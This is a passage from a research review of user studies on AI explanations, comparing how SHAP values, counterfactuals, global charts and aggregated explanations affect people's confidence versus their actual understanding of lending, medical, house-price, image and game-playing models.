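The changes in people's ratings after they saw their marks are hard to interpret. How far the ratings fell depended on how many questions people got right, so tiredness or boredom alone can't explain the drop. But crowd workers lowered their ratings even when they got 5 of 8 right, nearly twice the average score, while people in the moderated group who got 4 right did not. The crowd workers who got 5 right had probably learned a fair amount about the model and may have judged themselves too harshly. They may also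 have expected an easier test, or one that gave credit for near misses.

The 0.42-point rise is best seen as the effect of the whole interface, not of the SHAP values alone. Between the first two ratings, the crowd workers got the coloured SHAP values, the what-if tool, the option to load new samples, and more time, and anyone might feel they understand a model better after that. Only 53 of the 107 people raised their rating.

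So the explanations and the tools that came with them made people somewhat more confident, and these people then scored low on the test. But everyone who took the test had seen explanations, and people who hadn't might have scored even lower. In that case, some of the extra confidence would have been justified.

### Studies with a no-explanation group

Nobody seems to have repeated the lending study with the missing group. The closest experiment is in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021), which had 400 participants in France. They imagined that a bank's algorithm had rejected their loan application based on six facts. A quarter got no explanation, a quarter saw SHAP values for the six facts, and a quarter saw counterfactuals for the loan's size and length. The rest saw a table of points from a simpler model, which approves a loan if the total is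 high enough.

Everyone rated three statements from 1 to 7 and then answered two questions on each topic:

| | No explanation | SHAP values | Counterfactuals | Points table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand the algorithm" (rating) | 4.06 | 4.45 | 3.98 | 4.90 |
| Whether a fact helped or hurt (score out of 2) | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| "I know how to change my request" (rating) | 3.97 | 4.46 | 4.86 | 4.84 |
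| How to change the request (score out of 2) | 0.49 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| "I can predict other decisions" (rating) | 3.93 | 4.31 | 4.36 | 5.02 |
| Effect of different facts (score out of 2) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.22 |

People who saw the SHAP values were better at saying which facts had helped their application and which had hurt it. They also felt more able to predict other decisions, by 0.38 points, but their predictions were no better than those of people who had seen no explanation. This is the clearest evidence so far that people learn about one case from a local explanation and then overestimate how much they have learned about others. The rise in confidence is close to the 0.42 points in the lending study, although these participants had no extra tools.

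Counterfactuals look worse, because people who saw them were more confident about predicting other decisions but scored lower than people who got no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention to the loan's size and length and away from everything else. The questions were about the applicant's property and history with the bank. But participants could answer "I don't know", which counted the same as a wrong answer, so the lower score might mean that more people were wrong or that more people admitted they weren't sure. Only the first would be a sign of overconfidence.

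The points table, a global explanation, raised both confidence and scores. But it works because the model is simple enough to fit in a table, so this result doesn't show that averages or scatter plots would do the same for a complicated model.

The experiment had only two questions per topic, which is very few. The increase in confidence from SHAP values had a p-value of 0.04, which is weak evidence given 18 comparisons with the no-explanation group. John-Mathews also presents the results as preliminary, so the pattern should be tested in a larger experiment before anyone relies on it heavily.

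Other studies also suggest that a little information can make people feel they understand an algorithm. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, ran five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people, who generally saw medical algorithms as black boxes. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* describes one remedy the researchers tried, a single diagram of the criteria for judging photographs of moles (asymmetry, border, colour and diameter). People who saw it rated their understanding of the algorithm higher than people who didn't. The diagram gives general criteria and doesn't explain any particular diagnosis, so explanations that aren't local can also raise ratings. The ratings alone don't show whether people had learned as much as they thought.

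According to *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, knowing that they can get an explanation may give people a false sense of understanding, even if they don't read it. Sloman and Rabb found a similar effect with natural phenomena. This effect could account for part of the increase in the lending study.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations improve test scores. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with a model's help. Some saw no explanation, while others saw feature importance scores or one of two kinds of counterfactual. Participants then guessed what the model would predict for new houses, and there was no significant difference between the groups. In *Why not both?* (2023), people who saw explanations did better on a nine-question test than people who saw only predictions,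 including on questions where they had to simulate the model. Extra confidence would have been at least partly justified in that experiment, so a rise in ratings does not by itself show overconfidence.

A laboratory experiment proposed in 2026, but not yet run, would measure the gap between perceived and objective understanding for feature attributions and for counterfactuals. The researchers expect counterfactuals to create the stronger illusion of understanding because they are simpler and more intuitive, and they expect experts to be less susceptible. John-Mathews's results fit the first prediction.

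### Explanations that reveal gaps

Explanations can also make people notice how much they don't know. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied 43 people with no technical knowledge of AI, 12 individually and 31 in small groups. Participants read a mock newspaper article about an algorithm built for Austria's public employment agency to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, and rated their understanding from 1 to 5. They then worked with a collection of 36 short explanations about the data, the calculations, how counsellors would use the system and why the agency wanted it. They started with four of these and could request any of the others from a list.

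After the test, 12 people rated their understanding higher than before, 11 rated it lower and 20 gave the same rating. The average rose by only 0.02 points. Yet participants said in interviews that they understood the system better. One still called their understanding "good", but said it was much better informed than at first.

Schmude and colleagues call this calibrating understanding. People judge what they know against what they think there is to know, and the explanations had made the topic look bigger. If so, ratings can stay the same or fall while people are learning. This is a problem for any before-and-after study, including the one on lending, where some of the crowd workers may have lowered their ratings because the results gave them a better idea of what full understanding would involve.

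The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations kept ratings down. A few participants also seemed overconfident. One group of five job-seekers had trouble with the material and largely gave up, but two of them still raised their ratings, one from 2 to 4 and the other from 1 to 4. Each got two of the four tasks right, while random guessing would get 1.67 right on average.

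Still, the contrast with the lending study suggests a hypothesis: people might be less overconfident if an explanation included some indication of what it leaves out, such as a note that low income has a much smaller effect for most other applicants. The Austrian participants had a list of everything they hadn't read yet, whereas the lenders had a neat table that left out small effects and didn't show how much of the model's behaviour it failed to cover.

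### Self-explanation and feedback as remedies

Chromik and colleagues recommend building exercises like theirs into explanation tools, so that users find out early what they have misunderstood. In the moderated group, 85% of participants agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding, as did 69% of the crowd workers. The simplest exercise, asking people to write an account, worked only in the moderated group. The crowd workers needed to see their mistakes, and people who use a tool alone and in a hurry are probably more like them.

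Seeing them lowered people's ratings, but it's unclear whether the new ratings were more accurate. Chromik and colleagues would have needed a second test to find out. One participant said he would understand the model much better if he could do the task again, which may be true or may be more overconfidence.

Practice with feedback doesn't work for everyone. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts, using highlights that marked the part of the chart the AI had relied on. Participants did 20 practice rounds with the right answer shown each time, then 20 test rounds without it. Some groups got less accurate highlights, but even with completely accurate ones, only some participants did much better than chance.

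The practice didn't reliably teach people to judge their own understanding either. Their ratings were related to their test scores only in the group with completely accurate highlights, which is worrying because explanations of real models are usually approximations. Baer and colleagues also found that some people predicted the AI's decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it was using. A tool that checked only predictions would overestimate these people's understanding, and one that checked only written accounts wouldn't detect that they could predict the AI's decisions.

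A tool could combine the two by responding to what people write. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes an AI assistant that asks users to restate an answer in their own words and corrects any misunderstandings it finds. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) proposes giving people learning tasks after they watch explainer videos, to show them what they haven't understood.

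This should be easier with a predictive model than with most subjects, because software can check a claim about the model by running it. If a lender wrote that the model rates self-employed people in rural areas as high risk, the software could search for such applicants with a low predicted risk and show the lender a few. The lender would learn which belief was wrong, which they couldn't learn from a mark of 3 out of 8. An experiment on such software would need to test people again on new cases, because feedback that just made people doubt all their beliefs would also lower their ratings.

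## Tests of what people read into an explanation

People's ratings of their own understanding of a model reflect everything they believe about it, true or false. Researchers can also test for particular false beliefs by asking questions that an explanation doesn't answer and seeing whether people notice that it doesn't. In two large studies that did this, most people who had only the explanation didn't notice. One of the studies included global explanations, which were no better than local ones at preventing this mistake.

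### Statements that an explanation can't settle

Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied medical risk predictions using two models simple enough to explain exactly, so that inaccurate explanations could not account for any mistakes. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the other was a small decision tree. Both used measurements such as glucose, body mass index (BMI) and age to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. The 200 participants were crowd workers in the UK, and 79% said they had little or no knowledge of machine learning. About half saw explanations of the regression, and the rest saw explanations of the tree.

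Everyone saw four explanations in random order, each about a different person and disease:

- A feature importance chart ranked the features by how much the model relied on them overall.
- The model's structure was a diagram of the tree, or the regression's equation with a table of its weights.
- A decision surface plotted how one person's prediction would change as two of their measurements varied.
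- A counterfactual gave the smallest change in two measurements that would have reversed one person's prediction.

Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation always gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the decision surface showed whether raising a person's glucose to 135 would move them from low to high risk. It didn't show whether glucose and BMI influenced that person's result the most, because it left out the other five factors.

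| Explanation | Scope | Correct when the explanation settled the statement | Correct when it didn't | Were people who over-read it more confident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Global | 68% | about 20% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Model structure | Global | 50% | about 27% | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Decision surface | Local | 85% | about 24% | Not significantly |
| Counterfactual | Local | 53% | 39% | Not significantly |

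The 39% is the study's own figure, and the three approximate figures follow from its regression coefficients. Random guessing among three answers would get 33% right, so people did worse than guessing with three of the four explanations. They leaned towards a definite answer rather than guessing at random, as if a chart about a model must answer any question about it.

On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four. By the same estimates, they chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two kinds of statement apart.

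People who got more of the answerable statements right did no better on the unanswerable ones, which suggests that teaching users to read a chart correctly won't stop them from over-reading it. Participants over-read the importance chart and the decision surface most, and also found these two the easiest to understand. Xuan and colleagues conclude that easy explanations are more misleading. That is plausible, but four explanations are too few to establish a pattern.

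### Confidence in answers that aren't there

Participants were about 64% accurate on statements that could be judged from the explanations and about 28% accurate on statements that couldn't. They had some sense that the second group was harder, but their average confidence fell only from 72.4 to 66.7 out of 100.

People who read too much into an explanation were significantly more confident than people who recognized that they couldn't tell, but only when the explanation was one of the two global ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing the whole model kept people from overestimating their understanding.

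That result compares different people. The study also allows a comparison within the same people, and the importance chart again does badly. Participants were significantly less confident about the statement they couldn't settle when they saw a decision surface, a counterfactual or the model's structure. With the importance chart, their confidence did not drop significantly.

Still, the study doesn't isolate the effect of global versus local scope, because the four explanations also differed in format. One was a bar chart, one a diagram or an equation, one a plot and one a sentence. People may read more into a bar chart than into a sentence, whether the explanation describes one patient or thousands.

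The statements also differed between explanations. The statement that people couldn't settle from the importance chart was about direction, for example whether a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people know that diabetes is more common among older and heavier people, so they might have confidently answered "true" from their own knowledge. The statements for the other explanations were about which features mattered most, where general knowledge helps less.

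When Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) trialled their experiment on apartment prices for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, participants relied on their own beliefs about things like crime rates instead of reading the explanations. The researchers therefore renamed the features F1 to F5, whereas Xuan and colleagues kept the medical names.

The result for the model's structure is also weaker than it looks. A diagram of the whole tree shows everything the model does, so whether someone can infer that blood pressure had "the most impact" on a prediction depends on what "impact" means. A person who picked the feature at the top of the tree may have used a different definition. The p-value of 0.03 comes from one of four tests, so it isn't strong evidence. Xuan and colleagues also didn't test whether the confidence gap was larger for global explanations than for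 local ones. A gap can be significant in one group and not in another even if the two gaps are similar.

Both global explanations took their importance scores from the regression's weights or from how much each feature helped to build the tree, not from aggregated explanations of single predictions. The usual bar chart of average SHAP values looks the same and also leaves out the direction of each effect, so people would probably make the same mistake with it. A SHAP scatter plot does show direction and would have shown whether the statement was true. The study is therefore a reason to doubt that importance charts prevent overconfidence, but it provides little evidence about more detailed displays.

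A cleaner experiment would show everyone a bar chart for the same model, with half seeing the attributions for one person and half seeing the average attributions. Both groups would then judge the same statements about that person, about someone else and about people in general.

### From one case to all cases, and back

Xuan and colleagues say that people read too much about the whole model into local explanations, and too much about single predictions into global ones. Their 2023 study supports only part of this, because its statements about local explanations concerned only the person whose prediction participants were looking at. Participants were wrong about what mattered for that person's prediction, which is a different error from assuming that the same things matter for everyone.

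The interviews in *Explanation Navigator* come closer. Xuan and colleagues showed nine people without training in machine learning three explanations of one credit applicant's score: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and the curves that all nine took to hold for other applicants too. Participants also made a variety of unsupported inferences about the applicant in front of them:

- Four thought that the sign and size of a SHAP value showed how changing the feature would affect the score. One reasoned that three features had negative values, so the applicant needed to increase them.
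- Seven thought that the features in the counterfactual must have been the most important ones.
- All nine used the steepness or shape of the curves to judge which feature had mattered most.

Each inference is reasonable if the explanation works the way the participant imagines. A negative SHAP value means that the applicant's current figure lowers the score compared with the average, but it doesn't show whether a higher figure would help. Nothing on the screen corrected the participants' assumptions, and they rarely said that information was missing.

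One participant also showed a sign of confusion in the other direction. After seeing a local importance ranking, they couldn't understand why the global one differed. Someone who expects the two to match could easily use the global ranking to explain an individual decision, which Okeson and colleagues call an ecological fallacy.

Technical knowledge may make people more careful, although Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misused explanation tools. Jalali and colleagues tested 46 people with technical backgrounds, 24 with LIME and 22 with SHAP. Participants studied three explained predictions and then answered questions about new apartments. About three-quarters said afterwards that the explanations didn't contain enough information to apply to a new case. They were right, but they had just struggled with new cases, so their answer doesn't show what they would have assumed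 without the test.

Even these participants sometimes misjudged how well they understood the model. Of 20 asked to compare the first two test apartments, 15 said that the first was harder, and one explained that by the second it was clear how to use the charts. None of the 15 answered all the questions about the second apartment correctly. They may have mistaken their familiarity with the display for a better understanding of the model.

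The relationship between confidence and performance differed by type of explanation. SHAP users who described themselves as confident tended to score well. Among LIME users, the median score was 14 for people with average confidence, 11 for the least confident and 10 for the most confident. Experienced, confident LIME users often answered quickly and did worse than people who took their time. These groups had only about six to ten members each, so the pattern could be due to chance.

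Jalali and colleagues then showed everyone more explained cases close to the line between two price classes, including some the model got wrong. The number of people who answered correctly rose from 4 to 15 among LIME users and from 7 to 12 among SHAP users. This could mean that seeing more cases, especially the model's mistakes, helps people understand the model. But the test questions were the same as before, so some of the improvement may have come from a second try. LIME users also became more confident, which was probably justified.

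### Guessing a goal from a single decision

One test asks people to infer a game-playing agent's overall behaviour from a single decision. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. Each agent learned by trial and error to maximise its reward for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment in the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, chose which of the four goals the agent had, and rated their confidence on a 5-point scale.

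The 100 participants answered four questions with each of four explanations. One was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another was a graph, with a description, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps. The third was a sentence stating the agent's next action, and the last was a saliency map, an image highlighting the parts of the screen that influenced that action.

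| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers marked "confident" or "very confident" | Correct among those | Average rating of how much it helped understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With the next-action sentence, people did barely better than the 25% they would get right by guessing, yet they felt confident about more than half of their answers. Their confident answers were no more likely to be right than the rest.

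Participants thought the sentence helped them understand the agent's goal almost as much as the video did, but they answered nearly twice as many questions correctly with the video. Because the same people rated both on the same scales, this is good evidence that the gap between perceived and objective understanding is much larger for some explanations than for others. A sentence about the agent's next move is easy to follow, and people may have mistaken following it for understanding the agent.

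The video may have worked better because it was the only explanation that showed a run of decisions, which would be encouraging for displays that combine cases. But it was also the only one that showed behaviour directly, with no technical chart to interpret. The reward forecast also covered many future steps, but it helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it from the sign alone.

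All participants saw explanations, so the experiment can't show how confident people would have been from looking at the game alone. Participants also had to choose a goal, with no option to say that they couldn't tell. They could mark their answers as unconfident, but when shown the next-action sentence, they did so only 13% of the time.

### When the explanation is partly wrong

People can also form false beliefs because an explanation misdescribes the model, and users rarely know how accurate an explanation is. Baer and colleagues precisely controlled the accuracy of their highlights to see how much it mattered.

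The researchers simulated an AI that classified a jagged line by whether it had a peak or a valley at one particular place, and highlights marked that place. For three of the four groups of participants, the researchers moved the highlights sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was in the right position. The highlights looked equally convincing in all four groups. They never revealed the answer on their own, because people still had to look at the line underneath to work out what the AI was responding to.

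With fully accurate highlights, people predicted 69.0% of the AI's decisions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They predicted 62.5% correctly when the highlights were 85% accurate, 54.4% at 70% accuracy and 52.5% at 55%. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups was too uncertain to interpret. The 70% and 55% groups did not differ meaningfully, perhaps because even the 70% group had learned almost nothing.

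With less accurate highlights, people's opinions of their own understanding fell much less than their ability to predict the AI's decisions. In the group with fully accurate highlights, 59% said they understood how the AI worked, and 45% correctly predicted at least 16 of its 20 decisions. In the groups with 70% and 55% accuracy, 40% and 37% said they understood, but nobody correctly predicted more than 15. Only 6 of the 98 people in those two groups could name what the AI was looking for. Both groups had also been wrong about half the time in the practice rounds, where they saw the right answers.

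So users can't rely on their own sense of understanding to detect a bad explanation. But every group saw some highlights, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have claimed to understand the AI without them.

### Giving a range instead of a single value

One possible remedy is to give a range of values in the explanation instead of a single one. For example, a homeowner might learn that the predicted price would be lower if the house had anywhere from 85 to 95 square metres of living space. An ordinary counterfactual would give only one value, such as 90. Seeing a range might help people learn more about the model's general behaviour.

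Röber and colleagues tested this in their house-price experiment, where one group saw counterfactuals with single values and another saw them with ranges. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the AI's predicted price, with an explanation if their group had one, and estimated the true price. People who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than people who saw no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the study's adjusted scale. Errors weren't significantly smaller for people who saw single values or SHAP values, but the three explanation groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

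The ranges did not make people significantly better at guessing the AI's predictions later, so it is doubtful that the ranges helped them understand the model. In the first part, the AI's prediction was on the screen, and people could have improved their estimates by staying closer to it, without learning how the AI worked. In the final part, people who had seen ranges chose to rely on the AI more often than people who had seen no explanation, but only when they had all the information about the house.

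The ranges may have been too narrow for people to learn much from them. Each covered about a tenth of a feature's full span, so a set of ranges for three features covers about a thousandth of the possible combinations. People also can't tell from a range what happens outside it. Röber and colleagues didn't ask how confident people were in their guesses about the AI, so the ranges may have increased overconfidence, reduced it, or had no effect on it.

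### Telling people what an explanation leaves out

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, studied another kind of over-reading, in which people draw conclusions about the world from an explanation of a model. In two experiments with 364 participants in total, counterfactuals made people more likely to think that the features an AI used were causes in the real world, although most AI systems learn only correlations. A simple written warning about this weakened the effect.

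A warning can cover one common mistake, but an explanation leaves out too much for warnings to list. Xuan and colleagues first tried giving their nine interviewees more information instead, by putting all three explanations of the credit applicant on one screen. Together, the explanations answered every question the participants had, but most participants picked a favourite and used it for everything. One participant judged the features' importance from the curves, saw that the SHAP values agreed, and took this as proof that the curves were a good way to judge importance.

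A chatbot that answered questions by fetching the right explanation didn't reliably correct such beliefs either. Nine interviews are too few to show how often this happens, but they give reason not to assume that adding a global chart to a local one will prevent misunderstandings, because people may use the new chart to confirm what they already believe.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer a user's question. If it can't, the chatbot gives the reason and shows one that can. For example, if a user looking at the curves asks which feature matters most, the chatbot replies that each curve varies one feature and keeps the others fixed, so a curve can't rank the features. It then shows a chart that ranks them.

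An online experiment with 316 people compared this full version with a limited one that only explained why the question had no answer. A third of the participants had only the explanation and a short note. Everyone looked at two sample applicants, and the chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each. All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation on the screen contained the answers to four of them, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

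| Correct "cannot tell" responses | Explanation and note only | Chatbot explains limits | Chatbot explains limits and shows another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These improvements are large, and they probably didn't come just from people saying "cannot tell" more often. That should have made people do worse on the questions that the explanation did answer, but they did better on those too. With SHAP values, for example, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with the limited chatbot and 80.4% with the full one.

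Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions rather than the chatbot. Chatbot users read a page that asked them to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and suggested asking whether it applied to other applicants. People without a chatbot didn't see this page. They also spent less time on the study, about 10 minutes compared with 16.

This doesn't affect the comparison between the two chatbots, whose users had the same instructions and spent about the same time. Showing another explanation added 16 percentage points for SHAP values and 26 for the curves. Seeing a chart that answers the question may make it clearer why the original doesn't. No chatbot in the experiment showed the other explanation without mentioning limits, so the evidence that people need both the limits and the other explanation comes partly from the nine interviews.

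Participants took the test right after using the chatbot, with the same kind of explanation and probably many of the same questions in mind. It isn't clear whether they would be as careful a month later or with a different chart. One of the unanswerable questions about each applicant was whether a pattern held for other applicants, but Xuan and colleagues don't report those answers separately. So the improvement in recognizing that a local explanation isn't global could be larger or smaller than the average improvement.

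The researchers also didn't ask people how confident they were in their answers. Among people who saw SHAP values, those with the limited chatbot rated the explanation as less detailed than those with no chatbot did, probably because they had noticed the gaps. Those with the full chatbot rated it as significantly more detailed than those with the limited one did. Some of that increase may be justified, since the extra charts did fill gaps. But people with the full chatbot still gave wrong answers to about a third of the questions that the SHAP values couldn't settle. Only a confidence rating for each answer, like the one in the 2023 study, could show whether they were as sure of those answers as before.

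## Experiments that compare aggregated and individual explanations

None of the studies described so far gave some people individual explanations and others the same explanations combined. Researchers have rarely made this comparison. Those who came closest tested whether participants noticed that something was wrong with the model, but didn't ask them how well they thought they understood it.

### Finding a biased model

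Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018), in *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, asked 100 people to judge two models that sorted houses into high-priced and low-priced. One model had learned from biased data and, judging by participants' comments, tended to rate larger houses as cheaper than smaller ones. The models were 88% and 82% accurate. The biased one seems to have been the more accurate, presumably because the researchers tested it on data with the same bias.

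Two groups of 25 people saw a table of individual houses, and one group's table included an explanation of each prediction. The other two groups saw histograms that combined many houses, one group with explanations and the other without.

The histograms compared subsets, such as the houses that the model rated high and those it rated low, or its correct and incorrect predictions. For living area, each bar showed how common a range of sizes was within a subset. When the display included explanations, it also showed how important each feature was to the predictions and put the most important features first.

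This approach grew out of a year of work at a New York hospital. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes software for examining a model that predicted from patients' medications whether the hospital would admit them. The software explained each prediction by finding the smallest set of medications whose removal from the record would have reversed it. It then grouped patients with the same explanation and showed how often the model was right about each group. A bar chart of average SHAP values shows which features a model uses, but not where using them leads to mistakes. The hospital project was a case study and did not compare the software with other displays.

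In the house-price study, participants rated whether each model's predictions made sense, how accurate it was and how much they trusted it. They then said which model they preferred and why. The researchers counted how many people noticed the bias and how many preferred the right model.

Krause and colleagues conclude that people were better at finding the bias with aggregated explanations than with individual ones, and that individual explanations may have made people worse at finding it. They report two significant differences in bias detection (p = 0.0359 and p = 0.0311), which fit these conclusions. They also found one significant difference in which model people preferred (p = 0.0477) and one that wasn't significant (p = 0.0982). At most about half of any group noticed the bias, and at most about 40% preferred the right model.

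These p-values are weak evidence. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across four tests would usually require a p-value below 0.0125 on each, and none of the four is close to that. Groups of 25 also make the results sensitive to single participants. If 3 people in one group and 9 in another found the bias, a standard test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.047. If 4 people in the first group had found it instead of 3, the p-value would be about 0.11. Krause and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress and planned more targeted studies to confirm its hypotheses.

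The study also doesn't show whether anyone was overconfident. People can miss a bias but know that they don't understand the model, or find it and wrongly conclude that they now understand everything. The trust ratings don't measure overconfidence, because trust depends on more than understanding. A quarter of the people who found the bias still preferred the biased model, and one participant decided that the data was "more trustworthy than my common sense".

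*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports a larger set of experiments, which found a more predictable link between understanding and trust. In these experiments, 818 non-experts looked at various charts that explained models, some of them biased. When a chart was easier to understand, people noticed more bias and trusted the model less. But changing a chart so that people noticed less bias raised trust slightly, even though the model was just as biased and people understood the chart about as well. Higher trust is therefore a poor sign that people have understood more.

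### Whether grouping the data is enough

The house-price study included a group that saw histograms without explanations, which is the right comparison for measuring what the explanations added. Krause and colleagues did not conclude that explanations improved the histograms. There is good reason to expect little improvement on this task, because the flaw was a strange relationship between a house's size and its predicted price, which anyone can see by comparing the sizes of the houses in the two price groups.

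Even the histograms may not have been necessary. Krause and colleagues mention that two of the groups performed similarly, and these were probably the plain table and the histograms with explanations. If so, people with no explanations did about as well as people with combined ones, and combining the explanations mainly avoided the harm that individual ones had done. Krause and colleagues also note that people could find the bias with any of the four displays, and that histograms would do better with larger datasets, where a reader of a table has to extrapolate from a few rows.

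Individual explanations may have done harm by giving people more to read. A participant who spends ten minutes working out why the model gave house 14 a low price has less time to notice that it gave most of the large houses low prices.

One weakness of grouped data is that it can make a model seem to use a feature it ignores. Suppose a model predicts house prices using only the number of rooms. Larger houses usually have more rooms, so a histogram will show that the houses the model rates as expensive are also larger. A reader could conclude that the model uses living area, although changing the area would not change its predictions. A suitable attribution method would prevent this mistake by giving living area a value of zero. In the hospital project, Krause and colleagues first grouped patients by the model's prediction scores alone, and found that the groups mostly reflected patterns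 in the data instead of how the model made its decisions.

Aggregated explanations might help most when features are correlated, or when people need to know what would happen if one feature changed. The house-price task tested neither case. An experiment could test both by using two models that make nearly the same predictions, one relying on the number of rooms and the other on area, and asking people what each would predict for a large house with few rooms.

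### Explaining zebras

People in the house-price study had to spot a flaw, but predicting a model's outputs tests understanding more directly. In *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021), 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners saw 40 images and guessed whether an image model's first choice for each would be "zebra". An aggregated explanation didn't help them guess correctly.

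The explanations used six concepts, including stripes, a horse-like shape and a savannah background. To find out how the model represents stripes, for example, the researchers gave it striped and unstriped images and located the direction in its internal activity that separated the two. The model's "zebra" probability changes between a neutral starting point, such as a blank image, and a new image. The new image's score for stripes is roughly the share of that change that comes from moving in the stripes direction.

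The aggregated explanations were plots of a concept's scores over many zebra pictures. One group of 28 people saw these plots. Another 23 people saw the plots and the scores for each image they were judging. The remaining 27 saw no explanations. All three groups knew how accurate the model was and had seen examples of its training images.

| Explanation | Correct predictions of the model's choice |
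|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Aggregated | 65% |
| Aggregated and individual | 82% |

The aggregated plots may have made people slightly worse at the task, though the p-value of 0.03 doesn't account for the other comparisons. Adding individual explanations produced a large and significant improvement.

However, the individual explanations came close to revealing the answer. If an image had high scores for "animal" and "striped", the model probably called it a zebra. For a picture of a cross between a zebra and a donkey, every score was zero, and the model did not call it a zebra. In ordinary forward simulation, people see no explanation of the case they have to predict, but these experts did. The 82% therefore shows that they could read the scores, but not that they had learned how the model would treat other images.

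The experiment also does not show that people need both kinds of explanation, because no group saw the individual scores alone. Some participants said they combined the two, giving more weight to an image's score for a concept if that concept mattered more overall. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that their task favoured individual explanations and that many of the images were unusual.

The zebra study didn't report any confidence ratings. Some participants did ask whether the six concepts covered enough, and whether scores of zero really meant that the model would reject the image. Most people in Xuan and colleagues' experiments failed to notice such gaps. The zebra participants may have been cautious because they were experts, or because the instructions had told those who got explanations that other concepts might matter.

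### Showing several decisions by a game-playing agent

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) collected both test answers and confidence ratings in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained some agents to drive on a simulated highway and others to play Ms. Pac-Man, and gave each agent different priorities. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-hand lane. Participants compared these goals in pairs and said which one had higher priority for the agent, or that the two had equal priority.

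Such an agent normally estimates the total future reward of each action it could take, then picks the action with the highest total. Septon and colleagues trained theirs to make a separate estimate for each kind of reward and add them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the current situation, a is a possible action, and the sum runs over the kinds of reward c. The local explanation was a bar chart of the separate estimates. If the bar for changing lanes was much taller than the others, the agent was acting mainly to earn the reward for changing lanes.

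All participants saw eight situations for each driver and five for each Ms. Pac-Man player. For half of the groups, the researchers chose the situations at random from the agent's play. For the others, an algorithm chose the ones where the agent's decision mattered most. On the highway, these were situations with a large gap between the expected rewards of the best and worst actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, where several controller movements do the same thing, the researchers used the gap between the best and second-best actions. The global explanation was therefore a selection of important cases, much like the one that LIME's inventors proposed, and no display showed an average.

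After excluding people who failed attention checks or finished too fast, the researchers had 127 participants for the highway game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. The bar charts significantly improved people's answers in both games. Among people who had only videos, choosing important situations helped in Ms. Pac-Man but not in the highway game. Among people who also had bar charts, choosing important situations made no significant difference overall in either game.

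It may have helped with harder questions. Few people could tell that the driver described above cared more about speeding up than about changing lanes:

| Situations shown | Without bar charts | With bar charts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% correct | 44% correct |
| Important | 26% correct | 55% correct |

People who saw only videos scored below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, perhaps because they mistook frequent lane changes for a preference. The margins of error for these figures are wide, and Septon and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing no overall difference.

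The confidence ratings did not follow the scores. On the highway, the four groups were about equally confident. In Ms. Pac-Man, people who had seen only videos of random situations rated the displays a little lower. People with bar charts did better on the test than people with videos of important situations, but didn't give higher ratings. This suggests that people who had only the global explanation were more overconfident than people who also had local ones, the opposite of what one would expect if seeing one decision at a time were the main cause of overconfidence. Septon and colleagues don't report how confident people were in their wrong answers, which would have been a better measure of overconfidence.

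They also suggest that the bar charts may have suited the task too well. Participants had to identify the agent's priorities, and the bars were labelled with the possible answers. In Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man study, a graph that divided expected rewards by time step helped much less than a video did. In an earlier experiment, three of Septon's co-authors or their collaborators had combined videos with saliency maps, and the maps added little. A map can show that the agent is attending to a ghost, but not whether its goal is to eat the ghost or escape from it.

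### Feeling able to explain a recommender

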